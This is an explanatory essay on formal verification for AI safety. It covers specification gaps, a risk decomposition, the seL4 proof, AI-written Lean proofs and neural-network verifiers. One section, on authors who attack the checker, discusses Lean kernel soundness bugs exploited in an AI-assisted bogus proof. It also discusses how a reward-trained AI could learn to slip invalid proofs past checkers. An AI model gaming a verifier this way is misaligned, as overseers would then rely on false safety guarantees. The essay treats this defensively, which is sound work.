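# Specifying aligned AI and verifying it: which is the harder part?

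## What a safety guarantee is made of

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets a written requirement. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers have used it to build an operating-system kernel and a compiler. AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what people intend, including in situations nobody foresaw. Some researchers want to apply formal verification to alignment, so that a developer would have to prove that a powerful AI system is safe, in some exact sense, before releasing it.

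A safety guarantee needs a property, meaning something that should always or never be true of the system. It also needs assumptions about the world in which the system will run, and evidence that the system has the property if those assumptions hold. People who work on alignment disagree about which of these is the main difficulty. This matters in practice because better theorem provers do little good if the main difficulty is knowing what to prove.

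### One question, three inputs

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) describe verification as having three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and the property Φ. A program called a verifier checks whether S, running in E, satisfies Φ, and answers yes or no. It usually supports a "no" with a counterexample, which is a run of the system in which Φ fails, and sometimes supports a "yes" with a proof that other software can check.

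Seshia and colleagues use a self-driving car as their running example. For Φ they propose that the car keep a minimum distance from any object while it moves, which fits on one line. E is much harder to write down. In rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, let alone every way drivers and pedestrians could behave. S is difficult too, because it contains a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions a person wrote. Nobody has a mathematical definition of what makes something an image of a pedestrian, so they suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole car and leaving the network without an exact specification of its own.

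This is sensible, but a car can satisfy the one-line Φ and still be useless or unsafe. Because Φ applies only to a moving car, a car that never leaves the garage satisfies it. So does a car that has stopped in the fast lane, even as a lorry hits it from behind.

A property becomes a specification once someone writes it precisely enough for a proof or a program to check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the position paper for a family of proposals that would attach quantitative guarantees to AI systems, calls E, the mathematical description of the surroundings, a world model. The paper explains that a safety proof usually needs a world model because, without one, it can cover only the relation between a system's inputs and outputs, while most of the harms people worry about are outcomes in the world. Whether a chatbot's medical advice injures someone depends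 on facts about medicine and about the person who follows it, which are not in the text of the reply.

Verification means showing that a system meets a given specification relative to a given world model. Validation means checking that the specification matches what people want and that the world model matches the world. The computer scientist Barry Boehm, quoted in Baylor University's *The Difference Between Verification and Validation in Software Testing*, expressed the difference as two questions: "Am I building the product right?" for verification, and "Am I building the right product?" for validation.

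*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024), a talk by the maintainer of a popular software-testing library, distinguishes verification from validation using four levels, from top to bottom: properties, specification, implementation and reality. Verification connects the specification to the implementation, or to a model of it. Validation addresses the gaps between properties and specification and between implementation and reality, which a proof does not close.

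### A sorting program that sorts nothing

Suppose a programmer needs a program to sort a list of numbers, and specifies that "the output is in ascending order", meaning that each number is less than or equal to the next. A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this specification for every possible input, because an empty list has no neighbouring numbers to be out of order. The proof takes a line or two, and any sound checker, meaning one that never accepts a false statement, will accept it because it is correct.

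*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show that a verifier's inputs include the code and the specification, but not the plain-English request behind the specification. A University of Washington lecture slide, *Another classic mis-specification*, gives a variant for arrays in which a loop overwrites the array's contents with the numbers 1 to n, so the result is sorted but the original data are lost.

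The missing condition is that the output must be a rearrangement of the input. Princeton University's *Sort*, a textbook chapter for the proof assistant Coq (software in which people write proofs and a machine checks them), defines a sorting algorithm f by both conditions together:

for every list x, f(x) is a permutation of x, and f(x) is sorted.

The verifier now rejects the empty-list program, which it accepted before. Its counterexample is the input [3, 1, 2], for which the program returns [], which is not a rearrangement of the input. Only Φ has changed, since the program is the same and the checker is no stricter. A program that does sort its input now also takes more work to verify. For example, the Princeton chapter proves two facts about rearrangement and two about order before concluding that insertion sort is correct.

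A small mistake in the repair could have made the specification too weak or too strong. If the programmer had written that input and output must contain the same values, a program that turns [2, 2, 1] into [1, 2] would pass, because that wording doesn't require duplicates to be kept. Such a specification is too weak because it accepts bad behaviour. If the programmer had required each number to be strictly less than the next, no program could handle [2, 2, 1], and the specification would be too strong because it rejects good behaviour. A faithful specification accepts exactly the behaviour its authors intended.

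Even the Princeton definition captures only some of what a user may want. Someone who sorts a staff list by department may want people within each department to stay in their previous order, but the definition omits this requirement, called stability. It also sets no limit on running time, so a program that took a century to sort ten names would meet it. Whether these omissions are defects depends on what the user wanted, which isn't in the mathematics.

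The chapter acknowledges that "you can't prove that you have the right specification". Instead, it defines "sorted" twice, once by comparing neighbours and once by comparing any two positions in the list, and proves the two definitions equivalent. Agreement between independent attempts raises confidence, though both could share a blind spot (neither definition of "sorted" rules out the empty list). In a talk for AI Engineer (2026), Varun Pant, who leads verification teams at Amazon's cloud business, recommends the simpler methods of having someone review the specification or testing it on concrete inputs. Verification can't replace these checks. Amster and colleagues' collection includes 182 small programs that all pass the verifier even though their formal contracts disagree with their English requirements. The underlying benchmark required them to pass, so the figure doesn't estimate how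 often such errors happen, but it does show how easily one can produce them.

### The sum of four terms

Anyone deciding how much to trust a proof that depends on so much outside itself should account separately for the possibility that the argument is flawed. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains why for risks such as asteroid impacts and particle colliders. When an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result is the probability given that the expert's argument is sound.

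For an AI system the accounting goes as follows. Let H be the event that the system causes a certain harm during a stated period, say its first year of use. Three conditions have to hold for the guarantee to apply:

- W: the world fits the world model. (The running system is part of the world, so a mismatch between the model S and the real program counts as a failure of W.)
- F: the specification excludes the harm.
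- C: the proof system is sound, so that the accepted proof really is a proof.

The guarantee amounts to the statement that if W, F and C all hold, the probability of H is at most ε. For an absolute proof ε is zero, and for a statistical guarantee it is some small positive number. Either all three conditions hold or at least one fails, so

P(H) = P(H, and W, F and C all hold) + P(H, and at least one fails).

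The case in which everything holds contributes at most ε. The other case contributes at most the probability that something fails, which in turn is no more than the three separate probabilities of failure added together. Mathematicians call this last step the union bound, and it works whether or not the failures are independent. The result is

**P(harm) ≤ ε + P(world departs from model) + P(specification misses the harm) + P(unsound proof accepted).**

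The figures below are illustrative and describe no real system.

| | Starting point | Flawless proof | Model error halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.000001 | 0 | 0.000001 |
| World departs from model | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Specification misses the harm | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Unsound proof accepted | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Bound on P(harm) | 0.025101 | 0.025 | 0.015101 |

Halving the error of the world model lowers the bound by 40 per cent, while perfecting the proof lowers it by less than half a per cent. Work on any other term has little effect on the bound until the largest term has come down.

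The bound is crude in that it treats every failure of a condition as if harm were certain to follow. Ord and colleagues include the probability that harm follows a failure. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, the chance of a flaw in the report is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand. The total chance is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, while the union bound would give about one in a thousand. The union bound is much too pessimistic for an asteroid, since an error in the calculation doesn't change the asteroid's path. It is less clearly too pessimistic for an AI system that searches hard for ways to satisfy its specification, because the search itself may lead the system into whatever gap the specification left.

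Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into theory, model and calculation. Theory and model correspond to W, calculation corresponds to C, and nothing corresponds to F. They did not need a counterpart to F for asteroids, because everybody agrees on what an impact is, but people do not all agree on what counts as "harm caused by an AI system".

Of the four terms, only ε comes from the mathematics; people have to judge the other three. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. That is a rough guide from another field, but it gives reason to doubt a claimed failure rate of one in a billion. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems (2026)*, a guide to documenting the argument that a system is safe, recommends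 that reviewers of formal evidence check the tools, the match between the verified model and the real system, the assumptions, and the coverage of critical properties, as well as the soundness of the proof.

A safety guarantee also weakens the longer a system runs, even though the proof stays valid, because the world model has more chances to be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with probability at most δ at each step of a process (they write ε, which has another meaning here). A policy that provably satisfies its specification in the model will satisfy it in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. If δ is one in a million, that lower bound is 99.9 per cent after a thousand steps and 37 per cent after a million.

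### Which term is largest, and which is hardest to reduce

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for bugs in three pieces of ordinary software that keep data consistent across several servers, each with a machine-checked proof. The study found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. In one case, this code assumed that a client's request always arrives in one piece, and the server crashed when it received only half. Two more bugs were in specifications, and three were in the verification tools, including two that could make the verifier pass incorrect programs. The study found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves after more than eight months of searching.

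In terms of the sum, most of the bugs came from differences between the model and the world, and none came from ε. The sample is small, the three systems were research prototypes, and the study didn't cover the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifier. Still, it suggests that how large a term is and how hard it is to reduce are separate questions. The same researchers built a toolkit for testing the interfaces, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs, so the largest term was also fairly easy to reduce once someone knew where to look.

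The soundness term is not zero either, even with the best modern tools. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in the proof assistant Lean that let a bogus, very short proof of the theorem appear as checked. Developers can at least patch a bug in one piece of software, and Lean's developers have a patch for this one.

Nobody has a comparable count for advanced AI, so the dispute is about which of the four terms is largest there and which will be hardest to reduce.

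One answer is that the proof is the harder part. Hatfield-Dodds considers even a model with a few billion parameters (the numbers set during training) far beyond what verification tools can handle, and without a proof there is no small ε to put into the sum. Optimists reply that AI is removing this obstacle. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) gives them a strong example from ordinary software, in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years.

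Others think the difficulty lies in specifying the property to be proved. *Why Agent Foundations?* describes the view that alignment will make no substantive progress until someone answers basic questions, such as what it means for a piece of the world to optimise. On this view, even the most powerful prover would have nothing suitable to prove until those questions are answered.

Hatfield-Dodds objects that a proof relative to a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality closely enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

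Specification and proof may not be entirely separate tasks. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a verification company in *The proof is in the spec*, think that proofs have become so much easier to produce that the bottleneck is now specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. But they also say that trying to formalise a program forces people to reason explicitly about its behaviour. If so, working on the proof may be one way to find out what the property should have been.

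## Machine-checked proof: how it works, what it costs and what it takes on trust

When researchers verified an operating-system kernel in 2009, the proof took far more work than the program or its specification. AI systems now write much longer proofs in days. They can do this because a proof assistant separates finding a proof from checking it. Finding a proof may take ingenuity, luck and a lot of computing, but a fairly small program can check it by applying fixed rules. The rules are the same no matter who or what found the proof.

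### How a kernel checks a proof

Mathematics and Computation's *What is a formal proof?* (2016) defines a formal proof as a complete derivation tree. The theorem is at the root, each fork applies one rule of logic, and the leaves are axioms or assumptions. Ordinary mathematical proofs leave out most of the tree because a trained reader can fill it in, but a proof assistant needs all of it.

The part of a proof assistant that checks the tree is its kernel. (It is unrelated to the kernel of an operating system, which also comes up below.) In Lean, a statement is a type, meaning a description of what kind of thing an expression is, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. Suppose someone wants to prove that if A and B both hold, then B and A both hold. The proof is a small function. It takes a proof h of "A and B" and returns a pair: the second part of h, then the first part.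 The kernel checks it as follows:

1. Assume that h is a proof of "A and B".
2. By the rule for "and", the first part of h is a proof of A and the second part is a proof of B.
3. By the same rule, the pair (second part, first part) is a proof of "B and A".
4. So the function turns any proof of "A and B" into a proof of "B and A". By the rule for "if", such a function is a proof of the whole statement.

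If the author forgets to swap the two parts, step 3 produces a proof of "A and B" instead of the required "B and A", and the kernel rejects it regardless of what A and B are about.

Nobody would write a serious proof at this level by hand. Instead, people and AI systems write commands called tactics, which might simplify an equation or try a list of known results. A tactic is a program, and it may be long and full of bugs. It produces a proof object like the small function above, which the kernel checks from scratch. A faulty tactic can waste time or miss a proof that exists, but it can't get a false statement accepted unless the kernel or something beneath it is faulty too. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as the minimum machinery for building and checking expressions in Lean's logic. The kernel mainly works out the types of expressions, simplifies them, and decides whether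 two of them are equal by definition.

Isabelle, another proof assistant, provides the same protection in a different way. Only a small set of trusted functions can create an object that counts as a theorem, so the search code has to call them for every step.

This arrangement makes it safe, in principle, to accept proofs from strangers. Checking such proofs used to take mathematicians a lot of time, as the history of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, a prize announced in 1908 drew 621 incorrect proofs in its first year. Even Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof had a critical gap, which came to light two months into an intensive check by several mathematicians and took a year to repair. A kernel can reject bad proofs without taking up any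 mathematician's time. If a language model makes up a wrong proof, the kernel rejects it and the model only has to try again.

Someone still has to read the theorem, the definitions it uses, and the list of axioms behind the proof. The list also shows whether the proof has a gap, because Lean records any use of its placeholder for a missing proof. Definitions used only inside the proof need much less attention. If one of them is wrong, either a later step fails or the final theorem, which doesn't mention the defined object, follows anyway. A proof of Fermat's theorem can therefore be convincing even if it runs to millions of lines that no person has read. A theorem about software takes more reading, because its statement includes the whole specification.

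### What the proof of seL4 cost

seL4, the operating-system kernel verified in 2009, is a microkernel, a small core that controls memory and lets programs communicate. Klein (2009) describes the proof that seL4's C code does only what an abstract specification allows.

The proof uses a relation R between states of the C program and states of the specification. Suppose that the program is in state s, that the specification is in state σ, and that R relates the two. The team had to show that

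if the program can step from s to s′, then the specification can step from σ to some σ′ such that R relates σ′ and s′.

If the two start in related states, this keeps them related forever, so the program can never do something the specification forbids. (The team used an intermediate specification, so it proved this twice and joined the results.) The model of user programs lets them do anything to the memory they can reach, so the result covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones.

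Most of the labour went into invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that hold before and after every call. In seL4, for example, if object x refers to object y, then y contains a reference from which the kernel can find x. The code for deleting objects depends on this. The team proved more than 150 invariants, which took 80 per cent of the effort in the first and larger stage of the proof. Somebody has to think of each invariant, because it isn't in the specification or the code.

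Writing seL4's C code took about two person-months, after roughly two person-years on a prototype. The abstract specification took four person-months. The proof took about 20 person-years, of which nine went into tools and libraries that others could reuse and 11 into seL4 itself. The proof was 200,000 lines of Isabelle for 8,700 lines of C, and it covered only 7,500 of those 8,700 lines, according to the research group Trustworthy Systems.

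The proof work specific to seL4 took 11 person-years, 33 times as much work as the first version of the specification. Work on the proof later led to some 300 changes in that specification. Klein expected the proof for a second kernel of the same kind to take six person-years, still 18 times as much work as that first version. For a system like this one, whose desired behaviour people could write down in a few months, the proof was clearly more work than the specification.

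### From person-years to days

In *Prediction* (December 2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann used these figures to explain why so few companies verify their software. By his calculation, each line of C took 23 lines of proof and half a person-day of work, and for most systems the bugs cost less than that. He predicted that AI would soon write the proofs, making verification vastly cheaper and so bringing it into mainstream software engineering. The main difficulty would then be writing the right specification, which he considered much easier than writing a proof by hand.

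The part of the prediction about cost has held up well. Lean (2026), the proof assistant's own website, describes how Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs. A borrow checker rejects programs that use references to data unsafely. The proof was 39,000 lines long and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. Claude handled the routine cases and repaired proofs that broke after changes, but a person still had to supply the new ideas, and those for function calls took two days' work.

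By August people were supplying much less. Anthropic's agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean between 7 and 17 August 2026, using 13 million lines and about six billion tokens (the fragments of text a language model produces). Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* records that people occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project. The successful one used a shared graph of statements, from which dozens of agents could pick what to prove next. Other agents usually checked a statement before any agent tried to prove it, which caught several false ones. The agents were poor at predicting their own speed. On the fifth morning they planned one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, a major component, and they finished it that evening.

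The classification of finite simple groups was a larger job to formalize. It lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and obtained 43.1 million lines of Lean. They found 34 places where the published record needed more than a minor correction. The most serious problem was in an argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues describe taking a different route around it in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

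Line counts exaggerate the gap between these proofs and seL4's. About 2.5 million lines of the Fermat proof are generated boilerplate, and a shorter proof of the same thing is generally a better one. The elapsed time is more convincing evidence. The community project to formalise Fermat's theorem began in 2024, and its members expected it to take years. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads that project, says the result reveals a great deal about formalisation but nothing about mathematics.

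It bears less directly on software. Both theorems came with a human proof that the agents could follow and, where necessary, repair. A new program has no such proof, and somebody has to invent its invariants. Fermat's theorem is also true, whereas programs tend to have bugs, so an agent that gets stuck on a program has to work out whether the proof or the program is wrong. Verifying seL4's C code uncovered 144 defects in a kernel that students were already using. Unlike Fermat's theorem, which has an undisputed one-line statement, a program also needs a model of the processor or network it runs on, and people can disagree about what its specification ought to say.

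There is also more direct evidence that AI agents can find invariants for real code, at least for code with a clear mathematical purpose. Claude proved security properties in 123 open-source libraries, and ten AI agents wrote a compression library called lean-zip and proved it correct without human help. AI companies and specialists in proof ran these projects, so they provide little evidence about whether ordinary teams, such as one building a payroll system, have begun to write specifications. None of the projects concerns the behaviour of a trained neural network, where proof runs into other obstacles.

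### What seL4 and lean-zip take on trust

Every proof about a program has a trusted base, which is everything the proof relies on but does not cover. For seL4 the developers have published the list. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* includes:

- about 340 lines of assembly code (instructions written directly for the processor), and about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel up;
- a processor that works as the formal model predicts, within its operating conditions;
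- correct handling of the cache and of the hardware that translates memory addresses;
- devices that can write to memory directly but never overwrite the kernel.

The proof that secrets don't leak from one program to another also assumes that the model contains every channel through which information can flow, which the developers know is false. The model leaves out timing, so a program might still learn something from how long an operation takes. The theorem remains valid, but it covers only the channels in the model, which is less than a reader would expect if they knew only that seL4 had a "proof of confidentiality".

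A trusted base can shrink. In 2009 the team had to assume that the compiler, which translates C into instructions for the processor, made no relevant mistakes. For some types of processor, an automatic tool now checks the compiled result against the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. The developers think every item on the list could in principle be removed, except for some final assumptions about the physical world.

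Experience with seL4 suggests that what a proof covers matters a great deal. The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, despite more than 15 years of testing and use. In that time it found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. A functional correctness defect is a departure from the specification, so the count would miss an unwise specification. The record is still a good test of the proof assistant and the team's mathematical model of C, because an error in either could have let such a defect through.

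Researchers used about six years of processor time to test CompCert, a verified C compiler, on random programs. They had found errors in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested, but found none of those errors in CompCert. The bugs they did find in CompCert were in parts the proof didn't cover.

The test of lean-zip was harsher. Its main theorem is that for any data smaller than one gigabyte, decompressing the compressed data gives back the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how its author gave the code to a Claude agent in April 2026. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent used fuzzing, running the library on huge numbers of odd or broken inputs to see whether it failed. It did about 105 million runs over 19 hours, and also wrote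 48 files by hand that were designed to make the library fail.

It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find two faults elsewhere. One was in the library's archive parser, about which no theorems had been proved. The parser accepted the content size stated in a file without checking it, so a tiny file could make the program run out of memory and crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. For certain extreme sizes, the runtime reserved far too little memory, so data could overwrite adjacent memory. This fault affected every version of Lean up to that date.

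The parser fault is easier to deal with, because someone can extend the proof to cover the parser. The runtime fault is in code that every Lean program relies on, and proving more theorems about lean-zip would never have exposed it. The main theorem also applies only to data that lean-zip has compressed, whereas attackers send files that no normal compressor would produce. Fonseca and colleagues found most of their 16 bugs in the same kind of place, where verified code interacts with anything outside the proof.

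### Authors who attack the checker

Kleppmann was too optimistic about Lean when he described the proof checker, in his prediction, as a small, verified piece of code that makes it "virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past the checker".

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The disproof was invalid, but Lean accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language. According to a postmortem from Lean's developers, excerpted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions. Someone could hide a malformed expression there and use it to derive a contradiction. In Lean's logic, as in ordinary mathematics, every statement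 follows from a contradiction, so someone could have used the same fault to "prove" anything.

Nanoda checked the spot that the kernel missed, but it had an unrelated fault, and Kumar's proof exploited both faults. Nanoda's developers had fixed its fault about a week before the kernel bug became known. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

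Someone writing a proof would be very unlikely to trigger the kernel bug by mistake. Lean's normal front end, which processes what people write, catches the malformed expression, so an attacker has to bypass it and send definitions straight to the kernel. The postmortem describes the fault as an implementation error, not a flaw in the underlying logic.

The fault behind Trail of Bits' very short "proof" of Fermat's theorem is in a different layer. Lean can settle some questions by running compiled code and trusting the answer, which is faster than having the kernel work through the calculation. Trail of Bits found a low-level function for cutting up text that gave one answer by its logical definition and another when compiled. Trusting both answers led to a contradiction. The kernel was working correctly, and the list of axioms for the bogus proof showed an extra entry for the compiled calculation.

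Trail of Bits names no genuine theorem that depended on this fault. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's theorem can't have depended on it, because the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. That proof also passed nanoda, which never had the kernel bug behind the Collatz "disproof". Another kernel bug came to light in the same month as Kumar's. Patrick Hulin found it with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes (2026).

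| Fault in Lean, 2026 | Layer | What it allowed | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little memory reserved (April) | Runtime | Corrupted memory in a running program | A patch to the runtime |
| Bug 14484 (July) | Kernel | Any statement could pass | Checking the proof in a separate process |
| Bug 14576 (July) | Kernel | Any statement could pass | An up-to-date independent checker |
| Mismatch in a text function | Compiled code | Any statement could pass, with an extra axiom | Reading the list of axioms |

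These cases support a more general worry that proof checkers, which people built to catch honest mistakes, may not stop a dishonest author. Lean lets a proof run its own programs while Lean is processing it, in the same process as the kernel. This is convenient for mathematicians who want custom tactics, but a dishonest author could use it to tamper with the checker. Lean's developers already regarded this arrangement as unsafe. In May 2025, Rute (2025) had asked the Lean community for a checking tool that would withstand such tricks, and he wanted any failure of that tool to be taken as seriously as a bug in the kernel.

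AI makes the worry more pressing because a developer may train a system by rewarding it whenever the checker accepts its proof. If an invalid proof gets through once, the reward makes similar attempts more likely, even if the system has no intent to cheat.

A rough calculation shows how much this changes. Suppose that each of two checkers misses a certain kind of bad proof once in 10,000 times, independently of the other. Both miss it once in 100 million times, which sounds negligible. After 100 million attempts, though, the probability that at least one gets through is

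1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)^(100,000,000) ≈ 63 per cent.

The numbers are invented, and a system that learns from its near misses would need far fewer attempts. With an honest author, the risk depends on how often ordinary work happens to touch the faulty code, but with an author under this kind of pressure, it depends on whether a usable fault exists.

Defenders of proof assistants can reply that the attack surface is small and that developers can fix bugs in it quickly. Lean's developers released a fix for bug 14576 one hour after receiving the report. They merged a fix for the memory-safety part of the Trail of Bits bug about three hours after it was reported, though the rest took five days. Because a proof is a fixed object, anyone can also run old proofs through the repaired checker to find out which ones still pass. They can't do this with a human referee's judgement or a test that passed by luck.

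Independent checkers also help. For suspicious proofs, Lean's developers recommend a procedure that uses comparator, a tool that checks that the submitted proof establishes the intended statement from permitted axioms only. Comparator stopped bug 14484. According to Lean's note on that release (2026), it did not stop bug 14576, so the developers advise people to run a current version of nanoda too. Kumar needed two separate faults and one proof that exploited both, which is much harder than finding one fault. But the checkers have to be independent: a third checker, lean4lean, had the kernel bug because its treatment of the relevant definitions was copied from the official one.

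The kernel's size also matters. *Lean4Lean*, the paper on that third checker, notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel during its entire release history. Lean 4 added features to its kernel for speed, and these introduced some bugs. The paper lists nested inductive types, the kind of definition involved in bug 14576, among the added features. Isabelle's smaller trusted core doesn't guarantee soundness either. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

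The lean4lean project aims to go further and prove, in Lean, that a checker follows Lean's rules. This would remove programming errors of the sort that Kumar exploited, but not the need for trust altogether. Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency, so confidence that the rules are free of contradiction has to come from outside them. Few mathematicians worry about this. The proof that the checker follows the rules also needs a checker, though a fault would now have to affect both checkers to do harm.

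seL4's developers advise anyone who is worried about their proof to worry about its assumptions instead, because those are much more likely to cause problems. For a proof by people who were trying to get it right, the evidence bears them out. For a proof by an AI system under pressure to produce one, the advice holds only if somebody has isolated the system from the checker, read the axioms and used several current checkers that different people wrote. Timing matters as well. Three days passed between Kumar's publication and the fix, and a wrong answer about the Collatz conjecture hurt nobody in the meantime. If a proof is what permits a developer to release a powerful AI system, people need to find the fault in the checker before they act on the proof.

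## Proving properties of neural networks

The seL4 team could find its 150 invariants because people had designed the kernel and knew what each part was for. A neural network's weights are millions or billions of numbers set during training. Nobody chose them, and usually nobody can say what any particular one does. Someone who wants to prove something about the network has to work from these numbers without a design that explains them.

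The difficulty of proving properties of neural networks is the best reason to think that verification is the hard part of building safe AI, because it remains even when the property is easy to state. Suppose a company wants to show that no prompt of up to ten tokens makes its language model print a certain password. This specification is short and fairly unambiguous. But GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a sound verifier that only runs the model and checks its outputs needs, in the worst case, about as many runs as there are inputs, so a verifier has to use the weights to do better.

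### Exact answers, and why they can take so long

Most work on the problem concerns networks built from the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

relu(x) = max(x, 0).

Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and applies this function. The ReLU is either on, and outputs its input, or off, and outputs zero. Once it is fixed which ReLUs are on and which are off, the whole network is a linear function. Linear programming, a fast standard technique, can then check whether any input in a given region breaks a linear property. The difficulty is that a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, on-off patterns.

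*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) introduced an algorithm that skips most of the patterns. It extends the simplex method, a classic procedure for linear programming. The algorithm treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function, and fixes the violations one at a time. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only when a ReLU needs repeated fixes. If the algorithm finishes, it has either found a counterexample or shown that there is none.

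Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, recount, the proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c". A small network can represent such a list. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

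relu(c − a − b)

is 1 if that condition fails and 0 if it holds, so adding up one such term per condition counts the failures. A second output makes sure that the inputs really are 0 or 1. For each input x it adds x − relu(2x − 1), which is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive in between. The list has a solution exactly when some input makes both outputs zero. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT problem, and most computer scientists doubt that any algorithm is.

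NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and an NP-complete question can always be answered in principle, unlike the questions about programs in general that Rice's theorem covers. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, includes 100 networks that encode 3-SAT problems in this way, with up to 100 variables. Four tools settled all 100 in the 2026 competition, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

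### Bounds in place of cases

To handle larger networks, most tools give up exactness at first. They calculate a range, called an over-approximation, that is certain to contain every output the network can produce for inputs in the region. If the whole range satisfies the property, so does the network. If part of it doesn't, the result is inconclusive, because the network may never produce the outputs in that part. *Complete* tools keep going until they have an answer, while *incomplete* ones may stop at "unknown". *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete.

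The simplest way to get a range is interval arithmetic. Consider a tiny network that computes

relu(x) − relu(x), for x between 0 and 1.

If x lies in [0, 1], then x − x is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives the range [−1, 1] instead, because it subtracts one [0, 1] interval from another without tracking that both terms come from the same x.

Splitting the input interval gives a tighter bound. On [0, ½] each term lies in [0, ½], so the difference lies in [−½, ½], and the difference has the same range on [½, 1]. With n equal pieces the range shrinks to [−1/n, 1/n]. Proving that the output is within 0.01 of zero therefore takes 100 pieces, and a network with five inputs that each needed 100 pieces would take ten billion.

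Tracking the dependence on x works better. Since x is never negative here, each ReLU outputs x, so the difference is x − x = 0 and no splitting is needed.

The case where x runs from −1 to 1 is harder, because the ReLUs may be on or off. A method called CROWN puts each ReLU between two straight lines. If x lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

λx ≤ relu(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l),

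where λ can be any number from 0 to 1. Here the upper line is (x + 1)/2, so the difference is at most (x + 1)/2 − λx. With λ = 0 the bound is 1, no better than with intervals. With λ = ½ the x cancels out and the bound is ½. Splitting on the ReLU finishes the job. If it is off, the difference is 0 − 0, and if it is on, the difference is x − x.

| Method | x in [0, 1] | x in [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
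| True range | {0} | {0} |
| Intervals | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| Intervals, input cut in half | [−½, ½] | [−1, 1] |
| Linear bounds, best λ | {0} | [−½, ½] |
| Linear bounds, split on the ReLU | {0} | {0} |

α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, does this for whole networks. It searches for good slopes (the α in its name) and, if the bounds are still too loose, splits on a ReLU and feeds the condition "on" or "off" back into the bounds through further variables (the β). This is called branch-and-bound. A graphics processor can work through thousands of the resulting subproblems at once.

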